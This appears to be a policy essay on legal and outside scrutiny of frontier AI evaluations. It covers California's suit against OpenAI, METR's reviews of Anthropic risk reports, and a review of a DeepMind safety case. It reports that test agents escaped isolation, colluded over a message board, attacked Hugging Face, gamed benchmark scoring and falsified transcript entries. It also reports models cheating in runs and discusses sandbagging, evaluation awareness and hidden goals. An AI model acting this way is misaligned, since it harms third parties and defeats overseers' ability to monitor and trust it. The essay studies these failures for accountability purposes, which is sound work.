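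Two Californian bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury and property-damage cases. The certifying bodies would have had to keep documents about their work for ten years. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. Both proposals address a gap, since a later auditor may need the earlier auditor's working papers as much as the developer's.

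SB 813 also shows a risk in rewarding certification. If a certificate helps a developer defend itself in court, an injured person has to overcome the certifier's judgement as well as the developer's. That may be reasonable if the certifier tested the model thoroughly and kept its evidence, but it would be unfair if the certifier relied on a summary that nobody can now check.

### Tests of models that never come out

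Most documentation duties begin when a developer releases a model. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a frontier model available to others, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer could therefore test a model and decide not to release it without having to publish a report.

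The company might still use such a model internally. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The public doesn't see these summaries.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legal duties, so it does not fill these gaps. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the voluntary "statement of principles", which promises "robust internal controls". The accord also covers an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that falsely tells customers it has such controls might still break a consumer protection law.

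### What a subpoena adds

An embedded assessor can see only what its agreement with the developer allows, as the terms for OpenAI's four assessors show. A state attorney general can obtain information without such an agreement. In California, the attorney general can compel a company to produce documents and testimony before suing, and can ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses.

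Such demands can cover much more than a single evaluation. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI over its business practices and its effect on users. The coalition sought documents on subjects including advertising, health data, deep learning models and the tendency of models to flatter users, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

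After the attack on Hugging Face the following month, a smaller group of states first tried to stop evidence from disappearing. Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, reported their letter on 3 August. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, the 15 states wanted OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, avoid punishing whistleblowers, and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it had them under control.

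A letter like this makes later deletion hard to excuse, even though it isn't a court order. American litigants generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if they would normally delete it. If a party in federal court loses irreplaceable electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. California's courts can also draw an inference against someone who wilfully suppresses evidence. These rules resemble the presumption against a developer that can't produce its promised transcripts, except that courts enforce them.

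A company may still delete logs before states intervene. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, about three weeks before the states' letter became public. Any log on a two-week deletion schedule could have been gone by then, unless the company had already suspended deletion.

A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order is encouraging for auditors, but OpenAI's objection that it harmed users' privacy was fair, because most of the users whose conversations it had to keep had nothing to do with the dispute.

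### California's suit against OpenAI

California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. In the announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta argued that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models "either during model testing and development" or after deployment. His mention of testing matters because documentation laws mostly apply from a model's release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

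He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, which made the attack foreseeable. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its test environments, and broke its own internal policies.

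In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

OpenAI rejects this account. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, who said the suit appears to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company also points to the technical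 and independent reports it has published. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure of 80 counts incidents OpenAI reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that loaded a forbidden web page and one that stole a password might both count as a loss of control. Without records describing each incident, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI or the state is closer to the truth about how severe they were.

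The state relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company's public claims about its tests can become evidence against it. This could tempt developers to publish less, but SB 53 limits this for large developers by requiring them to publish something.

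California is seeking injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count misleading statements separately and reach a much higher total. Still, for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

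### Evidence from discovery, and its limits

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI. California could ask for discarded runs, internal warnings and the messages in which staff discussed whether to continue. It could also choose whom to question, whereas OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview.

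The public may see little of what discovery produces. Companies often obtain protective orders for trade secrets, and Myrow points out that the parties may settle before trial. Discovery must also be relevant to the claims. The suit concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so it could reveal much about the test environment and the monitors without resolving whether the company was right to release any particular model.

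Lawyers can also keep some documents confidential if they concern legal advice or preparation for a lawsuit. But running a sensitive review through a developer's lawyers wouldn't make the underlying facts or existing transcripts privileged. In a 2020 case about a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work. The bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

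Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other non-profits joined, takes the same approach against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If the case survives the early motions, critics could obtain evidence without waiting for a regulator. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. Since a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an organisation can sometimes do this by showing that it diverted resources to counter the practice it is challenging.

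Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order could take effect before a trial, which makes it one of the few legal tools fast enough to prevent a release, but a judge would have to decide with much less evidence than a trial provides.

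The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is looking at the whole industry. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters at the end of September 2026, though accounts differ on whether it began before or after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can compare companies, which METR deliberately avoided doing. It normally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, and Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years. A settlement order can require a company to keep specified records and accept outside assessments, often for 20 years. Such an order would help audits of future models more than it would help a review of the evaluation that prompted it.

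### Employees who report concerns

A subpoena is most useful when an employee has told the investigator what to ask for. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

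If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof could decide a dispute in which both sides give plausible accounts and some messages no longer exist.

Outside evaluators are not on the list of recipients. If California law applied to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, Korbak's warnings to superiors about monitoring would be closer to a protected report than his conversations with METR. He would still have to show that the warnings concerned a danger or breach the law covers, and that they contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. SB 53 may not cover an engineer outside the safety teams, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior.

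New York's general whistleblower law also covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of dangers to public health or safety as well as breaches of law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and job applicants, and requires employers to prove that any punishment was justified on other grounds. It protects public disclosures mainly when an earlier report led to no appropriate action or when the danger is imminent.

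Under these laws, a person's protection can depend on whom they tell. California's attorney general has asked anyone with information about the OpenAI case to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A safety researcher who reported a missing test run to the attorney general's office could have a strong claim to protection, but might have none if they reported it to an outside evaluator instead.

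## What happened when outsiders challenged an evaluation?

Lawsuits over AI testing have barely begun, so the best evidence of what challenges can achieve comes from outside reviews. Between August 2025 and August 2026, outsiders examined three of Anthropic's risk reports, a safety case from Google DeepMind, and the OpenAI test that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. They found mistakes, and Anthropic corrected several. But the reviews of Anthropic's and DeepMind's models began after release, and none is known to have led a developer to withdraw or restrict a model.

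### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field was very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research because it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the model wasn't close to automating those either. Because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, the claim that it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

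METR reviewed the argument in March and April. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, a summary of its follow-up with respondents, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, such answers are compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%. All 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%.

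METR also doubted that employees could judge this well. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards low answers, though METR considered this a minor issue. Anthropic stated in the title and opening line that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

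At first, three of the 16 employees thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only with the people who gave high answers could lower the result but not raise it, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been too pessimistic about the model.

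METR then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. Anthropic had claimed that the respondents were unanimous, so a single missing answer out of 16 made that claim inaccurate, even though it would hardly change an average.

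Two further objections concerned Anthropic's reasoning. First, its argument ruled out only full automation of AI research, but AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Second, Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for biology or cybersecurity, although METR thought the assumption was probably right.

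METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. By April it also had results from its own tests, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The absence of reports is fairly good evidence that the model lacks an ability thousands of customers would have noticed. This later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic didn't have it when it released the model, so it doesn't show that the company had good grounds for the conclusion at the time.

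On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood, and the updated version assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections. The updated version dropped only two issues, because Anthropic was expected to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" where the report described the software improvements more generously than the survey had. It kept all the criticisms of the survey's design and of the reasoning. METR recommends that people read the original, which is sensible, because in the summary of the updated version METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

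Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto. For its Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR had agreed not to reveal whether a company had dropped out.

Nothing suggests that the review changed how Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6, and METR hadn't asked for that. METR recommended a larger, more neutral survey and the use of earlier warning signs, such as the company's spending on AI research. In August Anthropic kept its rating for automated R&D at "low", though ai.rud.is thought the company held that view with noticeably less conviction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but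 hadn't.

### Two reports on sabotage

METR had reviewed Anthropic's arguments twice before. Both earlier reports were about sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe.

In the first, a pilot from the summer of 2025, Anthropic claimed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

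METR had unusually good access for this review. It saw the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or explain. For example, Anthropic had to state whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

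The checklist led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out instead of giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this exchange but doesn't reproduce the checklist answers, which Anthropic didn't allow METR to publish.

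This mistake came to light because METR asked a question precise enough that Anthropic had to go back and check, not because METR found it in a document. Specific questions may therefore lead an honest developer to correct itself, even if the reviewer can't verify the answers. A dishonest developer could have repeated that the pressure was negligible, and METR acknowledged that its process wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game it.

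An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but still thought that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without having to reason about them in writing, and that evaluation awareness might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

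Both models were already on the market, so the review came too late to affect their release, but it did have some influence on later models. Anthropic wrote that working with METR and its internal reviewers had led it to revise its threat models substantially and supported training changes meant to keep models' written reasoning faithful and easy to monitor.

The second sabotage report, from 11 February 2026, covered Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It looked for dangerous goals using simulated scenarios, inspection of the model's internal workings and monitoring of trial use. It found none, and argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these checks.

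METR could read the passages redacted from the public version and put questions to Anthropic's staff. Its main objection was that the checks might not be sensitive enough. Many relied on artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the checks had missed, so it suspected there was more. In its time-horizon measurements, METR had found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in 5. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models, so the increase is only suggestive.

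Anthropic's private answers both reassured and worried METR. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. METR first considered the information about this scan a significant issue, then downgraded it to a minor one after seeing more results. In the same correspondence, METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, which Anthropic staff had then briefly checked by hand. Anthropic also told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), this made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

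Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, six days after receiving a draft of the review. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of misalignment, when other stages of training could cause it too. The objection about evaluation awareness remained. METR agreed with the conclusion, but added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

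| Anthropic's report | Issues that METR dropped after revisions | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage pilot, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Net fall from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | Agreed |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | 2 significant, 6 minor | Agreed, partly because of weeks of public use |
| Automated R&D, Opus 4.6 | 1 significant, 1 minor | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report |

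The figures show that Anthropic was willing to correct its reports, but they don't measure how much safer its decisions became, because an issue could disappear whether the company had run a new test or added a word.

### Six outsiders and DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind made a more formal safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and the circumstances it operates in. The model didn't show both at the required level in DeepMind's tests, so DeepMind concluded that it couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals.

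The six reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. They had the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework, the model card, and tests that DeepMind had published for anyone to run. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers saw no internal analysis of how the model might cause harm and no description of how staff supervised it.

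They searched the argument for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in an argument. Some defeaters contradict the claim, while others remove its support but leave it possible. Suppose a developer argues that a model lacks stealth because it failed every stealth test. A transcript of a successful covert attack would contradict the claim. Evidence that the model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would only remove the support, since the model might still lack stealth. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence. If it accepts the remaining doubt instead, it should explain how large the risk is and why it's acceptable. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself, which many developers don't do, but it gave neither explanation.

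The reviewers most directly challenged DeepMind's argument that people under normal supervision can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change to a powerful system got through ordinary controls without anyone trying to hide it.

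The CrowdStrike example is strong, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks, because its losses were less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, so although they show that one change can do enormous damage without stealth, they don't show how often a deliberate attempt would get past the same controls.

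The reviewers then judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests. They found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the abilities it would need to cause harm in real use.

Finally, they wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify deployment, and it gives the developer a connected argument to answer instead of a list of complaints.

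- **Tests.** The first counter-case argues that DeepMind's tests can't show that the abilities are absent. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. It was also unclear whether the tested system had the tools and memory that it would have in use.
- **Oversight.** The second disputes the comparison with human employees. AI systems work faster, can all share the same fault, and may produce more than people can check. Supervisors also get tired, ignore frequent alarms and trust automated systems too readily.
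- **Organisation.** The third argues that no test of a product is enough by itself. In aviation and nuclear power, assessors also look at how the organisation designs, checks and runs its systems.

The third counter-case is the hardest for DeepMind to answer with better tests. It is also the least specific, since it would apply to almost any AI company's safety case. None of the three shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

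The reviewers were unsure whether the safety case had informed the release, because none of the three public documents explained its role. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not say which teams would use the model or for what. That could mean a few research groups or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind had meant the case only as research, it could fairly reply that this standard was too strict.

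They don't report any change to the safety case or to how DeepMind used the model. They think closer contact with DeepMind would have saved time. With quick answers, they could have rejected the case early because of its missing definitions and asked for the documents they needed, instead of spending weeks filling the gaps themselves.

### What the records of OpenAI's July test established

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack differs from the other cases because everyone already agreed that something had gone badly wrong. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on seven questions: which models had taken part, their instructions, their reasoning, the sequence of events, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's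 request, whether the benchmark had contributed.

The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had used. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't rerun the test with other instructions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

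METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) establishes that the isolation had failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the benchmark scored them. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Broken tasks can therefore do more damage than making a few results uninformative.

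METR checked whether the records were complete. OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which may have favoured agents that joined the attack over agents that saw the messages and stayed out. After METR pointed this out in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from agents that had used the message board. To test this larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. It estimated that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check because it compares two records that OpenAI had stored separately.

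The records were also reasonably trustworthy, but not beyond doubt. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Skilled tampering might leave no trace, but METR argued that if it had happened, it would have expected to find some partly successful attempts too, and it found none. Agents could also have altered the message board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, they had gained administrator rights on the machines that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages in any important way but couldn't rule it out.

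The greatest weakness was the analysis, much of which the investigators had left to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They left a large amount of data out of one draft figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any.

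The investigation's scope excluded several large questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, what in the models' training had caused the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR had earlier said that a full investigation should trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test the remedies, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The task METR received in November, studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, comes closer to the question about training.

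OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The private report had over 100, so METR had to paraphrase some of the rest. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted access like that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

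OpenAI helped the investigators substantially. It twice invited them back, supplied fuller data at their request and raised the limits on how fast they could analyse it. It also published its own report on the same day, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims. The investigation didn't cover remedies, so it can't show whether its findings changed any of OpenAI's decisions.

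### Which challenges needed inside information?

The objections in these five cases fall into four groups. A developer may have misreported its evidence, drawn conclusions that its statistics were too weak to support, used a test that doesn't measure what it should, or left a gap in its argument.

| Ground of challenge | Example | Did the challengers need non-public evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative | Yes, its private account of the follow-up |
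| Misreporting | Anthropic called the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning negligible | Yes, its answers to METR's questions |
| Weak statistics | 16 respondents, whose lowest possible answer covered 0% to 50% | Partly; the number was public, but METR got the questions privately |
| Invalid test | Opus 4.6 may have recognised artificial scenarios | No, though measuring the effect would take access to the model |
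| Invalid test | Impossible tasks in OpenAI's July test set off cheating | Yes, the transcripts |
| Gap in the argument | Anthropic ruled out only full automation of research | No |
| Gap in the argument | DeepMind assumed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth | No |

Misreporting is the hardest problem to find from outside because the public document itself is wrong, though comparing two public documents is sometimes enough. Anthropic's sabotage report stated that 0 of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher, but the model's system card disclosed that five had first answered otherwise. A careful reader could have questioned the figure by comparing the two, but only someone with inside information could have learned that one of the five never directly answered.

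Gaps in a developer's argument are much easier to find when the developer publishes it, which puts open developers at a disadvantage. DeepMind set out its reasoning step by step and received a long list of objections, while a company that publishes only its scores gives critics far less to attack. The reviewers of DeepMind's case praised its openness and worried that criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases. Requiring every developer to publish its argument would remove this disadvantage.

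Non-public evidence can also protect a developer from mistaken criticism. METR withdrew several objections to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report after Anthropic privately addressed them. For example, METR had asked for the model's score on a test of rare, deliberate failures. Anthropic had left the score out because it didn't trust the result. It told METR that the score was low, and METR dropped the objection. The public could see that METR was satisfied but had to take the explanation on trust until Anthropic added more to the report.

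### How often do developers respond?

These cases probably give too favourable a picture, because the developers involved cooperated with reviewers or at least published a detailed argument. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers a much larger group. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

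They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and attributed it to the finding.

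They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the warnings in the 86%. A developer that quietly fixes a problem, or announces a new filter without crediting the evaluator, counts as having no documented response. If an evaluator reports a problem privately and the developer fixes it before publication, the finding may never enter the data. Some of METR's objections disappeared from its reviews in this way. Both effects would make the true response rate higher than 14%, though nobody can tell by how much.

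Even so, the figure is a serious problem for a later auditor, who can't tell without a public response whether a company that was warned of a problem quietly fixed it or neglected it. The study also rightly sets a fairly demanding test. Adding the missing survey answer to Anthropic's report would correct the record, but it wouldn't mitigate any risk from Opus 4.6.

Casper and his co-authors compare evaluators of AI with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. In the cases above, only access and response worked reasonably well, and both depended on the developer's goodwill.

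### Challengers make mistakes too

A duty to respond would be unfair if the challenge itself were wrong and the developer had no way to show it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) document how easily this can happen. They used two small models with public weights to check whether five safety benchmarks measured what they should. In such an audit, researchers edit the test questions and see how the scores change. Scores shouldn't change much when only the wording changes, but they often should when an edit changes the content the benchmark is about, such as by making a true statement false.

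They ran into five kinds of error in their own work, none of them visible in the final numbers:

- Some edits never reached the model. On two benchmarks, one check of the software suggested that this affected 0.2% and 1.8% of the format edits. In the part of the software that produced the scores, it affected all of them.
- The program that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's responses on a test of truthfulness, and it counted the other 56% as wrong.
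- Some scoring methods didn't follow the benchmark's intended method.
- The calculation of uncertainty ignored the link between each original question and its edited version, which made the results look less certain than they were.
- Their main measure treated all benchmarks alike. On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the person in the question changes, but the measure gives that result a low score.

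The first error can reverse a conclusion. Li and colleagues divided the effect of content edits by the larger of the effects of two kinds of surface edit, with a minimum divisor of 0.01. If content edits and surface edits both change the score by 0.06, the ratio is 1, and the score depends on wording as much as on content. But if the surface edits never reach the model, their measured effect is zero and the divisor becomes 0.01. The same content edits then give a ratio of 6, and the fault in the audit makes the benchmark look excellent.

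None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six checks that Li and colleagues proposed, because they hadn't yet put two of the checks into practice. The study shows that competent people make such errors even while specifically looking for mistakes, but it covers only two models and one audit, so it can't show how common the errors are.

Challengers may also find a real error without being able to show that it mattered. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, treats a failure's presence and its effect separately. It covers 15 kinds of failure and records whether the failure is present in each of 120 combinations of benchmark and failure. Measuring a failure's effect requires comparing results with and without it, which was sometimes impossible because nobody could reconstruct the original configuration. A developer could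 then dismiss the error as harmless, even if the developer hadn't kept the settings.

The developer should therefore be able to see a challenger's code, settings and item-level results, just as the challenger needs to see the developer's. Li and colleagues introduced one of their errors while fixing another. Their new scoring program requested only the model's most likely next words, and when the words it needed to score weren't among them, the measured effect of the surface edits fell to exactly zero. They noticed only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after rerunning the audit. A developer with only the final ratios could not have found the error.
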